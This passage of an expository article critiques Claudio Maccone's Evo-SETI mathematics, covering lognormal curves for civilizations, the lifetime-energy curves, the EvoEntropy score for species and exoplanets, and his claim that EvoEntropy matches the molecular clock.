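Because every full curve encloses an area of 1, the curve for a short life must have a high peak. Maccone counted this as a merit of the theory ("Not a small result, we think") because, in his view, it explained the higher level of recent civilizations without any extra parameters.

But the area of 1 comes from probability theory, where the chances of all possible outcomes must add up to 1. Levels of civilization have no such fixed total. A civilization that went through the same stages as Greece in a tenth of the time would get a peak ten times as high, whatever it achieved. In the table, the shorter a civilization's lifetime, the higher its peak. The only exception is the order of Greece and Portugal, whose lifetimes differ by ten years.

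Napoleon's empire began in 1804, started to decline with the invasion of Russia in 1812 and ended in 1815. The history formulae put its peak in 1810, which is reasonable, but they give its curve a height of 0.195, about 15 times that of the United States.

The heights before the peak are just as implausible. In 1750, after Newton, Britain's curve is less than 2% as high as Greece's was under Pericles.

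Small changes in dates can also alter the ranking. Maccone dated the end of the British Empire to 1973, when the United Kingdom joined the European Economic Community. Moving the end to 1947, when India became independent, raises the peak height by 64% to 0.0138, above that of the United States. Moving it to 1997, when Hong Kong returned to China, lowers the peak height to 0.0064. The 1997 date is closest to how Maccone treated Portugal, whose empire he considered to have ended with the loss of Macau.

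The height changes so much because σ, which depends on the length of the decline, sets the width of the whole curve. Moving the end from 1973 to 1947 shortens the decline from 59 years to 33, which also makes the rise steeper, although nothing about Britain's rise has changed.

The American peak depends on Maccone's guess that the United States might yield to China in 2050. Moving the end date to 2100 lowers the peak to 0.0073, below Britain's. The lecture gives two senility dates for France, 1815 in the table and 1870 on the graph. Using the later date moves the French peak from 1732 to 1804 and raises it by 37%.

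It is also debatable whether every civilization has a date of death. *A Survivorship Pattern of Civilizations and Its Consequences* distinguishes those that collapsed, such as Rome and the Inca, from powers such as France that only moved down in rank.

The choice of civilizations helps produce the upward trend. Maccone acknowledged leaving out many empires for lack of time, including the Chinese, Persian and Mongol ones. If the Mongol Empire began in 1206, started to decline when Kublai Khan died in 1294 and ended in 1368, its peak height is 0.0095, which is higher than that of Victorian Britain six centuries later.

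In *New Evo-SETI results*, Maccone called his dates and curves "experimental results", but he took the dates from history textbooks and did not compare the curves' heights with any separate measure of development. Three dates always determine a b-lognormal exactly, so the fit is not evidence for this curve over another. The same paper introduced a triangular alternative whose height is 2 / (d − b), where d − b is the lifetime.

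Data exist for a real test. Iyigun (2009), in *Monotheism*, assembled the duration and peak land area of 277 civilizations between 2900 BCE and 1750 CE. Societies that followed Judaism, Christianity or Islam were more likely to survive and ruled larger territories at their peak. Land area is only a rough measure of development, but in that comparison the longer-lived societies had higher peaks, the reverse of Maccone's pattern. Seshat's *Polity Population* offers another measure, expert estimates of the populations of past states.

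### Curves for lifetime energy

Maccone realized that the senility date was the hardest of the three to find. In 2015 he worked out how to estimate it from birth, peak and death, and used these three dates as inputs for a new set of nine civilizations. This made the curves easier to draw, but because the peak date was now an input, it could no longer be used to check them.

In 2018 Maccone dropped the senility point altogether. His new curve, the "logpar", is a b-lognormal from birth to the peak and a parabola from the peak to death. The "logell", which Maccone (2020), in *Two Power Curves Yielding the Energy of a Lifetime in Evo-SETI Theory*, introduced, has a quarter of an ellipse in place of the parabola. The formulas for σ are

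logpar: σ² = 2(d − p) / (2d − b − p)

logell: σ² = π(d − p) / (π(d − b) − (4 − π)(p − b))

and in both cases μ = ln(p − b) + σ².

Maccone also dropped the requirement that the area under the curve equal 1. He now read the curve's height as power, both physical (in watts) and political, and the area as the energy a living thing uses over its lifetime. He made this change partly for SETI, and in *Energy of Extra-Terrestrial Civilizations according to Evo-SETI Theory* (2017) he argued that the energy available to a civilization depends on its star.

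To get the formulas for σ, Maccone looked for the value that minimizes the area, and he called this a principle of least energy. But the calculation holds μ fixed, so the date of the peak moves as σ changes. If birth, peak and death all stay at their given dates, the area keeps shrinking as σ grows, so there is no minimum.

Maccone used Rome as the worked example for the logell. He now put its peak in AD 117, under Trajan, 58 years later than the history formulae had given. With birth in 753 BC and death in AD 476, σ is 0.602, μ is 7.131 and the peak height is 0.000636, less than a third of the earlier figure.

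Maccone then varied the date of Rome's death. If Rome had died at its peak in 117, it would have used 0.5 of his energy units over its lifetime. As the date of death moves later, the total falls to a minimum in 301 and returns to 0.5 around 800. He linked the minimum to the troubled reign of Diocletian and the recovery to Charlemagne. With the logpar, these two dates are about 378 and 1400, which he thought suited Rome better.

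A longer life cannot lower the energy a civilization has already used. The total falls because each new date of death also changes σ, and with it the curve before the peak. The minimum is therefore the lowest total among hypothetical versions of Rome, not a low point in Rome's actual history.

Human biology allows a more direct test of the logpar curve. Maccone placed puberty where the curve rises most steeply, and the end of fertility where it falls back to its height at puberty. For a person who peaks at 40 and dies at 80, the formulas put puberty at 12, which is about right, and the end of fertility at 73, more than 20 years after the usual age of menopause.

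The new curves only partly remove the problem of the fixed area. The area can now differ between lives, but it depends only on the ratio of the time after the peak to the time before it. Two lives with the same ratio still have the same total energy, so if one is half as long, its peak is twice as high. Maccone also kept the old reasoning for people, suggesting that if everyone has the same total energy, someone who died young, like Mozart, must have had a much higher peak.

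Maccone allowed the energy scale to be changed, so a measured figure for energy use could set the curve's height independently of the lifespan. For Rome he supplied only the three dates, and he labeled the energy scale on his graph "arbitrary".

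## Scoring evolution in bits

Maccone's third calculation scores how evolved a species is. It has four steps:

1. Assume that Earth had one species 3.5 billion years ago and has 50 million today.
2. Treat this growth as the average of a geometric Brownian motion (GBM), with mass extinctions as random lows.
3. For every date, draw a b-lognormal whose peak lies on the growth curve. This curve stands for a species that flourishes at that date.
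4. Calculate the differential entropy of each b-lognormal. EvoEntropy is the fall in entropy since the origin of life.

For humans the result is 25.575 bits.

Maccone had first proposed a simpler unit, the "Darwin", in *SETI and Darwinian Evolution Merged Mathematically*. He put humans, as the dominant species, at 50 million Darwins, one for each living species. (Biologists already used the name "darwin" for a unit that J. B. S. Haldane proposed in 1949 to measure how fast a trait changes.) The base-2 logarithm of 50 million is 25.575, so the entropy calculation gives the same measure on a logarithmic scale.

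### Species growth and mass extinctions

The average number of species at time t is

m(t) = e^(B(t − ts)), with B = ln(50,000,000) / 3.5 billion years = 5.07 × 10⁻⁹ per year,

where ts is the date of the origin of life. The number doubles every 137 million years. On this curve Earth had only 158 species after the first billion years of life. Maccone compared the present species count and B to experimental constants such as the acceleration of gravity, but in the same 2016 paper he described the 50 million as an assumed value that biologists might replace.

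Random dips in a geometric Brownian motion (GBM) cannot account for sudden mass extinctions. Even in the most volatile GBM Maccone used for species, the count typically strays from its trend by only about 0.3% in a thousand years. Losing 70% of species in that time would be a fluctuation of nearly 380 standard deviations.

In *Evolution and mass extinctions as lognormal stochastic processes*, Maccone in effect gave extinctions a separate model. His example is the asteroid impact that ended the age of the dinosaurs, in which he let 100 species fall to 30, plus or minus 10, over a thousand years. He warned that this was only an exercise. The variance per year is about 10,000 times as large as in the model for ordinary growth.

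Maccone noticed that an exponential decline is still falling when the extinction is supposed to end, so he preferred a parabola, which levels off and then rises. But a parabola is symmetrical, so all 100 species are back after another thousand years, whereas paleontologists usually measure such recoveries in millions of years.

### The Peak-Locus Theorem

The theorem supplies the b-lognormal for each date. It sets the peak height equal to the average number of species at the date p of the peak:

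e^(σ²/2 − μ) / (σ√(2π)) = A e^(Bp),

where A is the present 50 million and p is negative for past dates. This is one equation with two unknowns, so infinitely many b-lognormals fit at every date. Maccone obtained a single answer by splitting the equation in two, with 1 / (σ√(2π)) = A and σ²/2 − μ = Bp. This gives

σ = 1 / (A√(2π))

μ = 1 / (4πA²) − Bp

b = p − e^(μ − σ²).

Maccone called it surprising that the equation could be separated in this way. But the separation is an extra assumption, which makes σ the same for every species.

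The general version of the theorem works for any average m(p):

σ(p) = e^(σL² p/2) / (m(p)√(2π))

μ(p) = σ(p)²/2 − σL² p/2,

where σL measures how strongly the species count fluctuates. The simpler formulas are the case σL² = 2B. In his 2020 book, Maccone renamed the result the "Overcome Theorem".

The theorem also equates the height of a b-lognormal, which is a density per unit of time, with the number of species, which is a count, so its results depend on the unit of time. With time in years, a species that peaks today has a σ of 8 billionths and a μ of practically zero. It is born one year before its peak, and its curve has a standard deviation of about a quarter of a second. With time in seconds, the unit in which Maccone stated B, the same species is born one second before its peak, and the standard deviation is 8 nanoseconds. The first species peaks at the origin of life but, with time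 in years, is born 50 million years earlier.

These curves therefore cannot describe how long a species lives or how it rises and declines. The choice of unit does not affect the final score, because the score depends only on the ratio between two species counts.

### Why the score is a species count

The entropy of a b-lognormal in bits is

H = [ln(σ√(2π)) + μ + 1/2] / ln 2.

Substituting the peak height P turns this into

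H = [1/2 + σ²/2 − ln P] / ln 2.

If two curves have the same σ, their entropies differ only by the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of their peak heights. The Peak-Locus Theorem has already set each peak height equal to a species count. EvoEntropy in the exponential case is therefore

EvoEntropy(p) = H(ts) − H(p) = log₂ m(p) = B(p − ts) / ln 2.

For other growth curves that start from one species, σ changes over time and adds a correction, but this never exceeds 0.115 bits.

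The score depends on the estimate of how many species exist. Mora and colleagues (2011), in *How Many Species Are There on Earth and in the Ocean?*, estimated 8.7 million species of eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi. Locey and Lennon (2016), in *Scaling laws predict global microbial diversity*, put the number of microbial species as high as a trillion.

| Species count | Number | Score in bits |
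|---|---|---|
| Maccone's assumption | 50 million | 25.6 |
| Eukaryotes (Mora and colleagues) | 8.7 million | 23.1 |
| Microbes (Locey and Lennon) | 1 trillion | 39.9 |

The score for humans would rise by almost 17 bits if biologists counted microbial species instead of eukaryotic ones, although humans would be the same. The three decimal places in 25.575 have no scientific meaning.

Maccone wrote in 2017 that the straight line of EvoEntropy shows how much any two species differ, and called this the key to cladistics. But the score depends only on when a species peaks, not on its ancestry. An oak and an octopus that peak at the same time differ by zero bits, and a bacterial species that appears today scores as high as humans.

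Mass extinctions expose the same problem. Maccone calculated the score from the average curve, so extinctions do not show up in it. If he had used the actual number of species, an extinction that killed 70% of them would have lowered the score by 1.7 bits, even though the surviving animals had not become any simpler.

### The Markov–Korotayev cubic

The Russian scientists Alexander Markov and Andrey Korotayev argued in 2007 that biodiversity over the past 542 million years fits a hyperbolic curve better than an exponential one. In an exponential, the percentage growth rate stays constant. In a hyperbolic curve it rises, which they explained by a feedback between the number of genera and the complexity of ecological communities. (A genus is a group of closely related species.)

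Maccone wanted to reconcile their work with his own, but he used a cubic polynomial instead of a hyperbola. He read the cubic's values off a graph in the Wikipedia article on Korotayev: one genus 530 million years ago, a maximum 400 million years ago, a minimum 220 million years ago and 4,000 genera today. The trend line on that graph is probably the cubic that Rohde and Muller fitted to marine fossils in *Cycles in fossil diversity* (2005).

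The cubic gave humans a score of 12.074 bits, less than half the earlier figure, and Maccone asked which model was correct. The difference comes almost entirely from the number at which each curve ends, not from its shape. The cubic ends at 4,000 genera. The base-2 logarithm of 4,000 is 11.97, and the correction for σ adds the remaining 0.11 bits. An exponential that rose from one genus to 4,000 would also give about 12 bits, while a cubic that ended at 50 million species would give about 25.7.

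The curve's shape does affect the score for dates in between. Maccone's cubic falls from 982 genera 400 million years ago to 559 genera 220 million years ago, which lowers EvoEntropy by 0.8 bits. The first four-limbed vertebrates, reptiles and dinosaurs all appeared during that interval, so a measure of how evolved life is should not have fallen.

### Is EvoEntropy the molecular clock?

Maccone considered the link between EvoEntropy and the molecular clock his most striking result. Both increase linearly with time, so he concluded that they are the same apart from constants. In *Evolution and mass extinctions as lognormal stochastic processes*, he took this as proof that his model of evolution was correct.

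To set a molecular clock, biologists count the differences between DNA or protein sequences from two living species and use fossils of known age to work out how fast such differences build up. They can then estimate when other pairs of species diverged. Emile Zuckerkandl and Linus Pauling developed the idea in the 1960s.

Motoo Kimura's neutral theory offers an explanation for the steady rate. Suppose a population has N individuals, each with two copies of a gene, and each copy has a probability u of a harmless mutation per generation. About 2Nu new mutations then appear in each generation. Each has a 1/(2N) chance of eventually spreading to the whole population, so the rate of lasting change is 2Nu × 1/(2N) = u. This rate doesn't depend on the size of the population or the number of species on Earth.

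EvoEntropy uses no genetic data. It is a straight line because Maccone assumed exponential growth and then took the logarithm, which turns any exponential into a straight line. Any two quantities that grow linearly from zero will match if one of them can be multiplied by a freely chosen constant, so EvoEntropy would match the time since life began equally well.

Unlike EvoEntropy, real molecular clocks also run at different speeds in different genes and lineages. They do not rank species, because humans and living bacteria have had the same amount of time to change since their last common ancestor. Maccone's cubic also contradicts the claim, because its EvoEntropy is not a straight line and falls for 180 million years.

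The exact straight line has a further cost. It requires σL² = 2B, but the median of a geometric Brownian motion (GBM) that starts from one species is

median = e^((B − σL²/2)(t − ts)).

If σL² = 2B, the median's exponent is zero, so the median stays at one species forever. Half of all possible histories would have less than one species today, and only about one in 700 would reach the average of 50 million. The standard deviation would be 2.5 quadrillion species, whereas Maccone's graph shows 50 million plus or minus 30 million.

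Using a smaller σL that matches the graph easily fixes this problem. The median today is then about 43 million, and EvoEntropy is no longer exactly linear but stays within 0.1 bits of a straight line. It still doesn't measure anything about genes.

### Placing an exoplanet on the scale

Maccone intended EvoEntropy as a scale for exoplanets, with zero at the origin of life and 25.575 bits for Earth today. At Earth's assumed rate of 7.3 bits per billion years, a planet where life began a billion years ago would now have the score Earth had 2.5 billion years ago.

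To use the scale, astronomers would need to know either how many species a planet has or when life began there. No telescope can count species on an exoplanet, and the age of a star gives only an upper limit on the age of life around it. Using Earth's growth rate also assumes that life on every planet evolves at the same speed as on Earth, which makes a planet's score just the age of its life in different units.

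Maccone concluded in 2017 that the theory could be extended to exoplanets only after SETI makes first contact with an alien civilization. That condition would leave out every planet inhabited only by microbes or animals, which the scale was also meant to cover.

### Entropy differences between civilizations

Maccone applied the same shortcut to the curves he had fitted to civilizations, taking the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of two peak heights. The difference between Greece's peak in 434 BC and Britain's in 1868 is 1.76 bits. He gives the difference between Greece and the United States as 2.38 bits, but the peak heights in his published table yield 2.35.

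The shortcut works only if both curves have the same σ. The Peak-Locus Theorem imposes that condition on species, but the curves for civilizations do not meet it. Greece has a σ of 0.737 and Britain one of 0.167. The full entropy formula therefore adds

(0.737² − 0.167²) / (2 ln 2) = 0.37 bits,

which raises the difference between Greece and Britain to about 2.14 bits. For Greece and the United States, it gives about 2.63.

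The best-known figure is the 3.84-bit difference between the Aztecs and the Spaniards. Maccone got it by converting an assumed gap in years into bits, not by comparing an Aztec curve with a Spanish one. He set the Aztecs at 3500 BC, his date for the wheel in the Old World, and the Spaniards at AD 1521, when Cortés completed the conquest. The line from Greece to Britain rises by 1.76 bits in 2,302 years, or 0.000765 bits a year. Multiplying that rate by the 5,021-year gap gives 3.84 bits.

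For the Incas, Maccone used 1532, the year Pizarro landed, and obtained 3.85 bits. He concluded that the Aztecs were very slightly more advanced, but the extra 0.01 bits comes entirely from his dating the Inca conquest 11 years after the Aztec one. He also compared the two empires directly, dating the Aztecs from about 850 and the Incas from about 1250, and found a difference of 0.3 bits, which is again just the 400 years between the dates multiplied by the same slope.

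Maccone gave the results for species and civilizations in the same unit, bits per individual, though neither calculation involves individuals. One bit corresponds to 137 million years on the species curve, so taking the shared unit literally gives the absurd result that the 3.84-bit gap between Aztecs and Spaniards equals about 525 million years of biological evolution.

### Reception and the singularity

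The evolutionary part of the theory has attracted little published discussion. Foucher, Hickman-Lewis and colleagues gave the clearest response from other astrobiologists in *A Statistical Approach to Illustrate the Challenge of Astrobiology for Public Outreach* (2017). They cited Maccone's idea that evolution grows exponentially, making civilizations more likely over time, and called their own model "less mathematically developed".

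They borrowed only the general idea that life has more opportunities to evolve as time passes. They used three stages, microbes, large multicellular organisms and civilizations, instead of a score in bits. They estimated the chance of reaching each stage from how early it appeared during Earth's habitable period. For example, multicellular life became widespread after 72% of that period had passed, so they gave it a 28% chance.

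Foucher and colleagues acknowledged that treating Earth as the model for all life is extremely hypothetical and even optimistic. Maccone's scale depends on the same assumption. But the Foucher team's stages are easier to connect with observations, because the team also considered which signs of each stage astronomers could detect, such as oxygen from photosynthesis.

There seem to be almost no detailed critiques by evolutionary biologists and almost no independent reviews of the biological claims in Maccone's books. In the acknowledgments of his 2016 paper, Maccone thanked the peer reviewers for accepting it exactly as he had submitted it. Writers on Big History, who look for common patterns from the Big Bang to human societies, seem to have made little use of EvoEntropy. Maccone had cited their view that progress keeps accelerating as support for his exponential, although Markov and Korotayev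 had found that a hyperbola fits the fossil record better than an exponential.

In *Kurzweil's Singularity as a part of Evo-SETI Theory* (2017), Maccone identified the "knee" of the exponential species curve, where it bends most sharply, with the singularity, the takeover by machine intelligence that the American inventor Ray Kurzweil expects around 2045. He argued that humanity is now very close to the knee. But the knee's position depends on the units of the graph. For the species curve above, it lies about 200 million years in the future if time is measured in years, and about 2.5 billion years in the past if time is measured in millions of years.
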